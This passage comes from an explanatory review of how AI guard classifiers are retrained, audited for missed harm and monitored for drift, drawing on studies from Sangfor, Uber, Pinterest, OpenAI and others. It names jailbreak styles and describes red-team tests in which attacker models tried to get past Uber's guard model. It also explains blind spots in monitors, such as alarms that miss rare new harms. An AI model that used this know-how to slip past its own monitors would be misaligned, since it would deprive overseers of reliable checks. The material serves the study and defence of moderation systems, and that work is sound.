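The novelty score doesn't depend on the guard model's verdict, so it can find harm that the guard model confidently passes, which OpenAI's high-scoring and uncertain routes can't. It would still miss new harm that resembles harmless training examples or is too rare to form a group of 30. The paper doesn't report how many of the threats Sangfor found came from this search, so the search's practical value is hard to judge.

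### Generated pairs and rebalancing

Once the security team confirms a threat, it writes a description of the threat and supplies at least 30 examples. Three language models then generate about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless.

For a jailbreak technique, the system works out the rewriting rules and applies them to requests that Sangfor staff have already labelled, so each rewritten request keeps its original label. Rewriting harmless requests in the same style teaches the guard model that classical Chinese isn't dangerous in itself. For a new kind of harm, the harmless examples cover the same subject as the harmful ones. For gambling, one harmful example is a question about which betting system for a dice game is more scientific, and one harmless example is a question about how banks can detect illegal flows of money. Without such harmless examples, the guard model might learn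 to block anything that mentions gambling or money.

Another step checks every label against rules written for that threat. This may be why Sangfor can rely so heavily on synthetic data, even though such data made OpenAI's classifier worse. Sangfor's labels either come from requests that people had already classified or go through a specific check, while OpenAI's unchecked examples took their labels from the prompts. The models that write the examples have also improved a great deal since 2022.

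The system then chooses which examples to train on. The deployed guard model classifies each one eight times. An example counts as hard if the guard model gets it wrong even once, or if its average confidence is 0.8 or lower. The system keeps every hard example. It also keeps some easy ones, up to half as many as the hard ones for the label the guard model already handles better, and up to a quarter as many for the other label.

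The round on role-play jailbreaks shows the effect. The guard model was blocking 67% of harmless role-play, so most of the hard examples were harmless. The totals in the paper imply these numbers:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Hard examples, all kept | 1,104 | 570 |
| Easy examples kept | 276 | 285 |
| Total | 1,380 | 855 |

The final set is still skewed towards harmless examples that the guard model misclassified, but less so than the hard examples alone. The easy examples help keep the model from getting worse at what it already does well.

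### How quickly does Sangfor close a gap?

Each round trains a new model on the data from all previous rounds, so that it can still detect earlier threats. The system accepts the model if its F1 is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the F1 on the new threat is below 90, the system generates more data. In the remaining cases, it tries to repair the model with reinforcement learning.

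A round takes about 16 hours, or 24 with reinforcement learning, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. People spend about two of those hours confirming the threat and preparing the examples, and otherwise step in only when the system has failed twice. Ming and colleagues kept the human confirmation step because it makes it harder for an attacker to feed the system misleading conversations. They also mention a release review, which presumably involves people too.

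Between April and June 2026, the system closed 14 of the 15 threats that needed an update. The other was an attack in a language with little training text. The models that generate the examples are weak in such languages, so the examples were poor. Before the change, Sangfor's staff had handled at most three or four threats a month.

The table gives F1 scores for the six threats the paper examines in detail. AdaptiveGuard, another self-updating system, learns from prompts that its detector flags as unusual.

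| Threat | Sangfor, March 2026 | Sangfor, after six updates | Best fixed guard model | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese rewriting | 72.7 | 96.2 | 93.4 | 93.6 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 99.1 | 27.1 | 18.8 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 88.8 | 70.1 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.2 | 84.2 | 86.4 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 97.9 | 86.6 | 94.5 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0 | 97.0 | 78.4 | 92.5 |

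Sangfor's scores on six general safety benchmarks changed by −0.2 to +3.0 points, so the updates don't seem to have damaged its other abilities.

Sangfor was evaluating its own product, and some of the comparisons favour it. The test sets consist largely of traffic that its guard model had misclassified, which lowers the March scores. The set for dangerous safety advice has only 184 examples. The set of false claims about territory includes a question that treats the Chinese city of Chongqing as part of South Korea. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.9 on this set, probably because its taxonomy doesn't forbid such claims. Sangfor's taxonomy follows local rules and includes subversion of state power, so the system can add political restrictions as quickly as safety rules.

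Three sets of attacks published by other researchers offer a more independent test. The updated model scored between 92.4 and 97.1 on them. It was well ahead of the best fixed model on classical Chinese, one point ahead on disguised mathematics and slightly behind on role-play. These sets contain no harmless examples, so a model that blocked everything would get a perfect score. Sangfor has released all nine test sets, which lets others check the results.

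### Did the rebalancing matter?

Ming and colleagues repeated two of the rounds with different selections from the same 4,000 examples:

| Examples used for training | Gambling (F1) | Role-play (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 | 97.3 | 98.5 |
| Hard examples only | 90.1 | 89.4 |
| Hard examples, with the shares of easy ones reversed | 94.0 | 97.3 |
| Hard examples, with Sangfor's shares of easy ones | 98.6 | 98.4 |

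Leaving out the easy examples clearly hurt performance. But Sangfor's selection did about as well as using everything, so its main benefit is a smaller training set (2,740 examples for gambling and 2,235 for role-play). The smaller size matters more over time because the same data is reused in every later round of training. Reversing the shares raised the number of harmless gambling messages blocked from 6 to 32 out of 399.

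Reinforcement learning helped more in the two rounds where F1 was below the threshold of 95, raising it from 92.7 to 96.7 on classical Chinese and from 93.5 to 98.4 on role-play. The paper includes no test without the harmless examples on the same subject, so it can't show how much those examples contribute.

### LiSA: storing corrections as rules

A developer can also use a correction without retraining anything. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks up relevant past examples and gives them to a language model along with the ad it has to judge. Google can use the system to enforce rules against a new kind of violation within days.

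Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, go a step further and turn corrections into written rules. They designed LiSA for AI agents that handle private data or use other software, where the right decision often depends on an organisation's own customs. It works like this:

1. Users report decisions that they think were wrong.
2. At the end of the day, a large language model turns the reports into a few general rules. One such rule allows people in confidential jobs to share public information.
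3. Where similar cases have different correct answers, the system adds narrower rules. For example, colleagues may discuss routine matters but may not share a client's insurance details without a good reason.
4. When a related request arrives, the system finds up to two rules of each kind and adds them to the guard model's prompt.

A general rule has to build up evidence before the system uses it. LiSA calculates a cautious estimate of the rule's accuracy, which the true accuracy should exceed with 95% probability. For a rule with *s* confirmations and no contradictions, the estimate is

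$$0.05^{1/(s+1)}$$

This gives 0.22 after one confirmation, 0.549 after four and 0.61 after five. A rule therefore needs five confirmations to reach the threshold of 0.55, or about seven if one report contradicts it.

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA in simulated deployments of five or ten days, with 50 or 60 requests a day. LiSA raised the average F1 of a small guard model from 0.818 to 0.962, compared with 0.936 for a system that stored only general rules and used them straight away. The narrow rules accounted for most of that advantage. The evidence requirement made little difference when all the reports were correct, but when 20% of the reported labels were reversed, LiSA scored 0.917 with the requirement and 0.854 without it.

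Reports from real users would probably be less helpful. In the simulation, LiSA received a report of every mistake and no false reports. Real users have a reason to report wrongful refusals but not harmful answers they wanted, so their reports would tend to make a guard model more permissive.

Real errors also aren't random. A group of users could all make the same false report, and the evidence requirement protects against this less than it seems to. A new rule starts with one confirmation for each of that day's reports that supports the same decision (allow or refuse), even reports about a different subject. Five reports in one day could therefore be enough to put a rule into use.

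### Persona Guardrail: revising written categories

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber revises the instructions for a guard model that checks messages to and from its AI agents. Each agent has lists of what it should and shouldn't handle. A ride-booking assistant, for instance, shouldn't give medical advice. One guard model serves many agents, and Uber changes the model's behaviour mainly by editing these lists.

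Before each revision, Uber splits its examples into one set for suggesting changes and another for testing them. It keeps near-duplicates and messages from the same attack campaign in the same set, so that a revised list can't pass the test merely because it fits a message already seen.

To find errors in live traffic, a stronger model judges each sampled exchange without seeing the guard model's verdict, which could bias its judgment. Reviewers then decide the cases where the two models disagree and check a sample of those where they agree. Because the stronger model also judges exchanges that the guard model allowed, this method can find harmful exchanges that the guard model confidently classified as safe, as long as the sample includes them.

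A separate program groups the errors and drafts changes to the lists. It can't change labels or the lists in use, and it can't approve its own draft. Uber tests the draft on clear-cut cases, attacks and samples of live traffic, and a person reviews it. The new version then runs in shadow mode and on a limited share of traffic before it fully replaces the old one. If something goes wrong, Uber can restore the old version.

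In a test with 2,000 messages, revising the list of allowed requests once cut the number of forbidden messages that got through from 99 to 47, while the number of legitimate messages blocked fell from 37 to 36. Nearly all the improvement came from harmless requests outside the agent's job, where detection rose from 83.3% to 93.5%. Detection of attacks rose only from 96.8% to 97.0%, so the test is better evidence that revision clarifies the agent's job than that it stops attackers.

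That revision drew on mistakes in the same test set, so the researchers also tried it on separate parts of the data. Accuracy rose from 91.9% with the original list to 96.1% after one revision and 96.7% after two. The second revision let fewer forbidden messages through but raised the share of legitimate messages blocked from 2.7% to 3.9%. The researchers tested each version on a different part of the data, so some of these differences could be due to how hard the messages were. The parts also resemble one another, because many of the attacks were generated from templates. Uber reports that in production the system wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate messages and wrongly allows less than 2% of forbidden ones.

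Written categories are easy for staff to read and correct, but they would also be useful to an attacker. Uber had several language models try to get past the guard model, giving them different amounts of information. The exact list of allowed requests helped them most. Even with the list, the most capable attacker failed more than 85% of the time. The test may understate the danger, though, because the attacking models often refused to write attacks.

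## How can training on flagged cases mislead the classifier?

If a team labels only the messages its classifier flags, it will learn which flags were false alarms but never see the harmful messages the classifier let through. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of child-abuse hotlines, where the outcome of a case becomes known only if a worker decides to investigate.

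Suppose a classifier screens 100,000 messages, 100 of them harmful. People label everything it flags, and the team retrains it on those labels. The new version screens another 100,000 messages, again with 100 harmful ones.

| Classifier's decision | True label | Label the team has | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Harmful | Harmful | 60 | 50 |
| Flagged | Harmless | Harmless | 140 | 50 |
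| Passed | Harmful | None | 40 | 50 |
| Passed | Harmless | None | 99,760 | 99,850 |

The team can measure the rise in precision from 30% to 50% because it has a label for every flagged message. It can't tell from its data that recall has fallen from 60% to 50%. It finds 50 harmful messages instead of 60, but it could easily conclude that users had sent fewer harmful messages.

Recall can fall like this because 140 of the 200 new labels are "harmless". Retraining on them makes the classifier less likely to flag similar messages, including some that are real threats. The damage is greater if, to save labelling work, the team adds passed messages to the training set as harmless examples. The 40 missed messages would then be wrongly labelled and train the classifier to repeat its mistakes.

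### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed this kind of feedback mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. They studied software that uses crime records to decide where to send officers. Officers discover crime only where they are sent, and the software then uses those discoveries to decide where to send them next.

The paper doesn't discuss moderation, but its model works as an analogy. Suppose a team has two queues of conversations to review, one for scams and one for threats, and divides its time according to past finds. An urn holds one red ball for each scam found so far and one black ball for each threat. Each review has three steps:

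1. The reviewer draws a ball at random and puts it back.
2. The reviewer reads a conversation from the queue that matches the ball's colour.
3. If the conversation is harmful, the reviewer adds another ball of that colour.

Suppose 10% of the scam queue and 11% of the threat queue are harmful. To divide its reviews in proportion to harm, the team should give threats 11/21 of them, or about 52%. Ensign and colleagues proved that in their urn model the threat queue's share tends to 100% instead, so the team eventually reviews almost nothing but threats.

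The third step causes the problem, because it counts finds without allowing for how often the team looked. If there are *S* red balls and *T* black ones, the chance that the next ball added is black is

$$\frac{0.11\,T}{0.10\,S + 0.11\,T}$$

when it should be 0.11/0.21. A queue that gets 90% of the reviews will produce about nine times as many finds as the other, even if both are equally harmful. Those finds then seem to justify the 90%.

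The theorem describes the very long run. With rates this close, the number of threats found grows on average by a factor of only 2.14 each time the number of scams found doubles. If the two counts start equal, threats don't reach 90% of reviews until the number of scams found has grown about 3.5-billion-fold, which is further than any review team will get.

Early luck matters much sooner. If both queues are equally harmful and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, threats' eventual share of reviews is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Starting with ten of each narrows the likely range to 29–71%. The team doesn't discover in either case that the two rates are the same.

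A larger difference in rates, or discarding old finds, can speed up the process. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each ball in the urn a 1% chance of being removed each day. In proportion to these rates, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days the model moved towards sending every patrol there.

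### Do independent reports fix the problem?

Residents also report crimes in places that officers don't visit, and users likewise report messages that reviewers would never have read. Ensign and colleagues give a formula for the result when a system counts both reports and its own finds. For rates of 10% and 11%, it gives these shares:

| Weight given to reports | Share of reviews that go to threats |
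|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 5% | 71% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52% (correct) |

Giving reports even a small weight prevents the complete runaway, but some distortion remains as long as cases the team finds itself count at all. The formula also depends on reports reflecting the true rates, which Ensign and colleagues admit is doubtful for crime. It is even more doubtful for a chatbot, because users have little reason to report harmful help they asked for.

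The paper's correction is to ignore a share of each queue's finds equal to that queue's share of reviews. If threats get 90% of the reviews, the team ignores 90% of the threats it finds and 10% of the scams when it updates the urn. Each queue then gains balls at 9% of its true rate (0.9 reviewed × 0.1 kept for threats, 0.1 reviewed × 0.9 kept for scams), so the urn settles at the right proportions. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, the records it received were filtered in the same way, and its predictions then varied around the correct share, though with a lot of noise.

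### How moderation differs from the urn

The most important difference is that a moderation team can label a random sample of messages, as OpenAI did in its selection cycle. The classifier's past decisions don't affect what that sample contains.

The urn also stores only counts, whereas a classifier learns from the text itself, so examples of threats may help it recognise harassment. But a classifier gets better at finding the kinds of harm most common in its training data, which could make the feedback stronger than in the urn, where the rates never change. Few teams would want to divide their reviews in exact proportion to how common each harm is, since a rare harm can be much more serious than a common one.

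If a team labels only messages that score above 0.5, a threat that scores 0.02 has no chance of being labelled. In this respect, moderation can be worse than the urn, where both colours always have some chance of being drawn.

### What happens in working systems?

The social network Bluesky publishes its moderation labels, so outsiders can check them. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) judged 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful or sensitive and 1,000 random posts. They agreed with 83.7% of the labels in the first set (the precision). Among the random posts they found 27 that were unsafe, and Bluesky had labelled six of those, a recall of 22%. With only 27 cases, the true recall could be anywhere from about 9% to 42%, but even the top of that range is far below the precision.

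Ten of the 27 posts belonged under labels that Bluesky applies mostly by software, such as pornography, and Bluesky had caught six of them. The other 17 belonged under labels that depend mostly on people, such as rudeness and threats, and Bluesky had caught none. Singh and colleagues explain that moderators usually see only posts that someone has reported or the system has flagged. If Bluesky trained a classifier for threats on its moderators' decisions alone, the training set would lack the threats that moderators never saw.

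Anthropic has used random samples of conversations to check its own classifiers. *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that groups conversations by topic while protecting users' privacy. A Claude model scored how concerning each sampled conversation was, and Anthropic compared the scores with its classifiers' flags for each topic. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged CV advice and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters.

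This check covers conversations that the classifiers passed, but Anthropic treated the Claude model's scores as correct, so harm that both the classifiers and the model missed would have stayed hidden. The tool also looks for patterns across many conversations, so it can't find an isolated case of extreme misuse.

A flag can also change the human decision that later becomes a label. On Wikipedia, a machine-learning system scores edits, and the interface highlights those above certain thresholds as possibly damaging. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) compared edits with almost the same score on either side of the lowest threshold. Editors undid 5.5% to 5.8% of those just below it and 16.8% to 17.7% of those just above.

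If Wikipedia trained its next classifier on these decisions, part of what the new classifier learned would come from the old one's flags. But the editors don't seem to have followed the flags blindly. Other editors were no more likely to overturn a reversal when the system had flagged the edit, and at the higher thresholds they were slightly less likely to if the edit's author had no account. The flags probably drew attention to real damage. If so, similar damage just below the threshold often went unnoticed and would enter the training data as harmless. Uber avoids this kind of influence by hiding the guard model's verdict from the second judge.

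In real moderation systems, researchers have observed both selective labels and human decisions that depend on flags. But none of these three studies followed a classifier through repeated retraining, and the evidence that the resulting errors grow from round to round comes from proofs and simulations.

### The price of a random audit

The obvious remedy is to have people label a random sample of all traffic, whatever the classifier's scores. This gives an unbiased view, but *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) points out that measuring misses takes a far larger sample than measuring false alarms.

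Threatening hate made up 0.03% of the random samples in Markov and colleagues' experiment. At that rate, a team that labelled 10,000 random samples would find about three cases. If it found exactly three, it could conclude only that the true rate was probably between 0.006% and 0.09%. To estimate the rate to within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence, the team would need to label about 320,000 samples. If the classifier already catches most threats, even that many samples would contain few of the missed threats it needs to learn from.

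Sampling costs less if the team first divides the traffic into groups. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, examined an EU law that requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. To show that a filter can have high accuracy and still work poorly, they built one from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million news comments. It classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

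They then estimated how many toxic comments the filter had missed. A second classifier scored the comments that had passed, and the researchers grouped them by score. They drew a random sample from each group, looked up the human labels, and weighted the results by group size. Groups with almost no toxic comments needed few labels, which left more for the uncertain groups. The best version needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling. A poor second classifier would reduce this saving but wouldn't bias the estimate, because people decide every label and every group gets sampled.

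### Weighting by the inverse of the selection probability

A team can also correct for uneven sampling after it has labelled the messages. Each harmful message counts as 1/*p* messages, where *p* is the probability that the team would select it:

$$\text{estimated number of harmful messages} = \sum_{\text{harmful messages found}} \frac{1}{p}$$

Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 of a million messages. The team labels a tenth of the flagged messages and a hundredth of the rest.

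| | Messages | Labelled | Harmful messages found | Weight | Estimated total harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 10 | 3,000 |
| Passed | 990,000 | 9,900 | 3 | 100 | 300 |

Of the 10,900 labelled messages, 303 are harmful, which suggests a rate of 2.8% if the messages are not weighted. The weighted estimate is 0.33%, or 3,300 in a million, which puts the classifier's recall at 91%. This estimate is still rough because it relies on three messages. Chance variation in that count alone means recall could be anywhere from about 77% to 98%.

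The method fails if some messages have zero probability of being selected, and no later calculation can correct for this. If the team had labelled no passed messages, its estimate would have left out the 300 misses. It would have counted only 3,000 harmful messages and put its recall at 100%.

Pinterest has used this kind of weighting daily for over a year. An item is more likely to enter the sample if many people saw it or a safety model gave it a high risk score (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). The system adds a small constant to each risk score so that every item has some chance of being sampled. Using the risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, compared with sampling by views alone.

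Relying too heavily on the scores when choosing a sample makes estimates less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising the risk score to the fourth power made the margin of error 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score. Harmful items with low scores then almost never enter the sample, and each one that does counts for a huge number of others. Mathematically, each item needs only a nonzero chance of selection, but a one-in-a-billion chance is little better than zero in practice.

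The labels also have to be very accurate. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of the apparent violations are mistakes. Pinterest uses a language model for most of the labels and has people check a random part of each day's sample. If *L* is the rate the labeller reports, *r* its recall and *f* its false-positive rate, the corrected rate is

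$$\frac{L - f}{r - f}$$

### User reports and outside tests

Audits of rare harms yield few misses, so teams also need to search for misses directly. User reports can reveal harmful messages that the classifier passed with full confidence. But Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and how much harmful content people saw, so reports are a poor way to estimate how many such messages exist, even though they are good for finding new examples.

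Red-teaming and test sets from other organisations can also find blind spots without using the classifier's scores, but a successful attack in a test is little evidence of how often real users try it. Lee and colleagues argue that because safety classifiers share blind spots, audits shouldn't rely on them. Replacing one guard model with another may therefore leave the same cases undetected.

A team can also look for missed harm by searching for content similar to harm it has already found. Singh and colleagues took 336 images that Bluesky had labelled and found the most similar unlabelled image for each. Of these, 36 were unsafe and had been missed by both Bluesky and a reconstruction of its automated system. By comparison, 336 random posts would contain only about nine unsafe posts of any kind.

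In 22 of the 36 cases, the image classifier had detected something but scored it below Bluesky's threshold, so labelling borderline cases might have found them. It wouldn't have found the other 14, which scored low in every category Bluesky's rules use, though they scored high in others. The search itself would miss any harm that doesn't resemble a known example.

### When a model labels its own training data

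Because labelling is expensive, many teams let a model do some of it, which creates another kind of feedback. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied a model that labels new data and then trains on a mixture of its own labels and human ones, to learn when a bias in the labels would grow and when it would stay stable.

The way the classifier assigns labels makes a large difference. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 ambiguous jokes about violence and judged 30% of them harmful, but nothing in the text distinguishes the harmful ones. A classifier that assigns the more likely label will mark every such joke harmless. If the team adds 200 new jokes labelled by people and 800 labelled by the classifier, the harmful share of the training set falls from 30% to 18%. The next classifier will then give such jokes an even lower probability of being harmful.

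If the classifier instead labelled a random 30% of the jokes "harmful", the share would stay at about 30%. It would make more mistakes on individual jokes, since random labels would be right 58% of the time and always choosing the likelier label would be right 70% of the time. Because sampling preserves the overall proportion, it suits data for retraining better than decisions about users.

Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on how far the bias can grow, however many rounds of retraining there are:

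$$\text{growth in bias} \le \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

Here *m* is the number of human labels added in each round, *k* is the number of labels added by the model, and *δ* is the largest possible difference between a newly trained model's bias and the bias of its training data. If half the new labels come from people, the bias can grow to at most 2*δ*. If a fifth come from people, the limit is 5*δ*. With no new human labels, there is no limit.

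The proof assumes that the mix of incoming data never changes and that the human-labelled examples are a fair sample of it. Moderation often breaks both assumptions, because traffic changes and the classifier's output determines which messages people label. A team that has people label only flagged messages therefore can't rely on this limit.

The researchers also ran simulations. The table shows three in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels or text.

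| Task | What they measured | In the human data | First model | Last model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing people in photos of activities that mostly show women | People described as female | 70% | 90% | 97% |
| Completing sentences by sampling words | Toxic completions | 23% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Completing sentences with the likeliest wording | Toxic completions | 23% | 14.5% | 11.5% |

The photo model started with a large bias, and 16 rounds made it worse. In the sentence tasks, which ran for 13 rounds, sampling kept toxicity stable, while choosing the most likely wording pushed it further below the level in the human data. Feedback tends to exaggerate whichever error the model started with, so a classifier that flags too little could come to flag even less.

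The errors can stay small. In a fourth simulation, half of the images showed dogs, and the model was already accurate. After 90 rounds with 80% machine labels, it overused the label "dog" by only 0.8 percentage points, and its overall accuracy had improved because it had more data.

### Language models that label data for their own judges

The labeller is often a larger language model, not the classifier itself. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI says GPT-4 sped up the development of moderation classifiers in two ways. It applied draft content policies to test examples, and its mistakes showed where the policies were unclear. It also produced first labels for training data, which people then reviewed. OpenAI warned that such classifiers need continued testing because they could worsen biases in moderation.

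GPT-4 was also one of the models being judged. During its training, another copy of GPT-4 graded its answers against written rules and supplied part of the reward. OpenAI then measured the finished model's safety partly by counting how often its moderation service flagged the model's answers. The report shows how easily these roles can overlap, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4 shaped its own test results, because it doesn't say whether GPT-4 had labelled data for the version of the service used in that test.

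Errors can stay hidden when a language model labels the classifier's training data and the classifier then checks that same model's answers. Suppose the language model doesn't recognise a certain euphemism for a drug and labels conversations that use it as harmless. A classifier trained on those labels will probably miss the euphemism too. When it later checks the language model's answers, the two will agree, which will look like evidence of safety.

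A language model's labels can also differ from people's on a large scale. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Haiku, a small Anthropic model, labelled 1.25 million news comments. It flagged 65% of the comments that human raters had labelled toxic and 19% of the rest. Because the raters had labelled most comments non-toxic, these figures imply that they agreed with only about a fifth of Haiku's flags. A classifier trained on Haiku's labels would learn to flag what Haiku flags instead of what the raters considered toxic.

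Qwen3Guard is a more recent example of the overlap. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the team built the guard model from Qwen3 and wanted it to recognise a "controversial" category between safe and unsafe, but had few examples of that category. The team split its training data in two, trained models on one part, and used their votes to label the other. It then used further models to clean up noisy labels. In the refusal experiment, the guard model supplied the reward for Qwen3-4B, so a Qwen3 model learned from a judge built from Qwen3. However, one of the team's reference judges, WildGuard, came from outside the Qwen3 family.

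The same problem can arise when a language model writes the examples but doesn't label them. Feng and colleagues report that guard models wrongly treat refusal wording as a sign that a response is safe. They trace this error to training data written by safety-trained models, which tend to refuse harmful prompts.

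## How is a classifier kept accurate when traffic and models change?

Even a classifier trained on well-chosen, accurately labelled data can lose accuracy after release, because people start sending different messages and developers change the rules and the models it is used with. Four kinds of change cause most of this loss, and they need different remedies.

A classifier misses more harmful requests as new kinds appear. When Piet and colleagues did not retrain their jailbreak detector, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

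A change in the mix of ordinary users can also change the error rates, even if nobody behaves worse. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless medical questions and 0.5% of other harmless messages. If a hospital adopts the chatbot and medical questions grow from 1% to 20% of harmless traffic, the false-positive rate rises from about 0.5% to 1.4%, although the classifier would still give each individual message the same score.

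When a company revises its content policy, a classifier's previously correct verdicts can become wrong. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) tested three classifiers on a rule that forbids a chatbot from agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if its answer contains nothing harmful. Two of the classifiers had never learned this rule, and on one dataset their recall was about 12 points lower for it than for the rules they had learned.

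Finally, a developer may release a new version of the model that the classifier checks, or of the classifier itself. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes a replacement classifier that covered more kinds of harm and had recalibrated scores, so thresholds chosen for the old scores might no longer suit the new ones.

### Why the block rate can stay flat

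A company can always see how many messages it blocks, but that count leaves out harm the classifier misses, so the block rate is an unreliable measure of how much harm users are sending. Suppose a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate screens 100,000 messages a day. If 500 threats in unfamiliar slang replace 500 harmless messages and the classifier catches ten of them, the company sees only about five more blocks that day, because the classifier would have wrongly blocked about five of the harmless messages.

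| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Harmful messages blocked | 900 | 910 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 990 | 985 |
| All messages blocked | 1,890 | 1,895 |
| Harmful messages that get through | 100 | 590 |

*DriftGuard* reports a similar pattern in real comments from news sites. When a classifier trained on older comments was run on comments from 2017, the share it flagged fell by only 0.1 percentage points, but the toxic comments it missed rose by 1.2 percentage points as a share of all comments. A monitor that compared the general wording of old and new comments stayed far below its alarm threshold, because the change was concentrated in attacks on identity groups.

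The researchers could count the missed comments only because people had already labelled them, and live traffic has no such labels. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that a classifier's accuracy could fall from 95% to 80% without producing any error signal. Leong tested a monitor that compares the classifier's recent scores with an earlier sample. Its false alarms rose 5.4-fold on a varied mix of production traffic unless Leong first recalibrated it on representative traffic. A change in ordinary users can easily set off a monitor like this even when harm has not risen.

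### Estimating which verdicts are wrong

Sandoval and Topcu try to detect drift by estimating how often the classifier is wrong. They use a language model, GPT-5 Nano, to label example exchanges according to the company's content policy. They then use those labels to train two linear probes on the classifier's activations. One probe estimates the chance that an exchange the classifier called safe is harmful, and the other estimates the chance that an exchange it called unsafe is a false alarm.

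The two kinds of error have different causes, so signals that predict one well may predict the other poorly. In all 60 comparisons, the corrected verdicts matched the policy labels more often with a separate probe for each kind of error than with one shared probe.

The system reverses any verdict that is more likely to be wrong than right. Across three classifiers and two datasets, this caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful exchanges that the classifiers had missed. Where it caught 81%, the classifier's false-positive rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%, but the rate fell in three of the six combinations of classifier and dataset. The method also helped with the new rule about agreeing to harmful requests. On the dataset with the 12-point gap, it raised recall for that rule to within 1.8 points of recall for familiar rules.

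These results measure agreement with GPT-5 Nano, which supplied the labels for both training and testing. When Sandoval and Topcu tested against human labels instead, agreement improved in four combinations and fell in two. WildGuard's agreement with people on its own dataset fell from 98.7% to 95.7%. GPT-5 Nano agreed with the same people only 93% of the time, so WildGuard probably learned some of GPT-5 Nano's mistakes.

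### An alarm that adds up evidence

The same estimates drive an alarm. A few suspicious verdicts in a row mean little, so the system uses a cumulative sum, which adds up small signs of trouble over many exchanges. In its standard form, the calculation is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

Here *x* is 1 if an exchange's verdict looks likely to be wrong and 0 otherwise, and *k* is a little higher than the normal rate of such verdicts. The alarm goes off when *S* reaches a set level. Suppose 5% of verdicts normally look suspicious and *k* is 0.07. *S* then tends to fall by 0.02 per exchange, so it stays near zero. If the rate rises to 10%, *S* grows by an average of 0.03 per exchange and reaches 30 after about 1,000 exchanges. The system keeps separate sums for safe and unsafe verdicts, so the alarm also indicates which kind of error is becoming more common.

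To test the alarm, Sandoval and Topcu left ten categories of harm out of the probes' training data. They then added one category at a time to recorded traffic that Llama Guard 3 was screening, raising the category's share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 exchanges. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%.

By then, the new category is already common. On this schedule, about 420 exchanges from it would have arrived before its share reached 11.5%. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of OpenAI's prompts, and a new harm that rare would probably never set off the alarm.

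The alarm also went off in 14 of 90 runs with no added harm. A simpler monitor, which compared the classifier's scores with earlier ones, detected all 100 cases at a median share of 13.4% and had no false alarms in 90 runs. The simpler monitor may be better for detection alone. The probes' main advantage is that the company can retrain them without changing the classifier.

### What happens after the alarm?

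Sandoval and Topcu's repair sequence has four steps:

1. Label 300 fresh exchanges from the current traffic and retrain the probes.
2. Test the new probes on 300 other labelled exchanges. Accept them if recall is no more than 5 points below its level before the drift and the false-positive rate is no more than 5 points above.
3. If the probes fail, label another 300 exchanges and try again, for up to four attempts in total.
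4. If the fourth attempt fails, fine-tune the classifier itself.

Of the 100 cases, 79 passed within this budget, 64 of them on the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600. With every available example, 87 passed.

Recall improved in only 44 of the 79 cases described as repairs. It stayed the same in 27 and fell in eight, so in 35 cases the old probes had caught at least as much harm as the new ones. In those cases, the alarm had detected a real change in traffic, but the system probably had not needed repair.

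The test in step 2 is also rather small. With 300 exchanges, measured recall has a standard error of 3 to 7 points, about as large as the permitted drop. Sandoval and Topcu used the fine-tuning step in only one case. In that case, retrained probes on the original classifier failed a test of 300 exchanges but passed one of 2,820 exchanges, so the fine-tuning may have been unnecessary.

The system treats the traffic after each repair as the new normal, so repeated repairs can cause it to miss later categories. In tests that introduced several categories in succession, the last category set off no alarm in two of the five sequences. In the longest sequence, material from earlier attacks made up more than half of the "normal" traffic.

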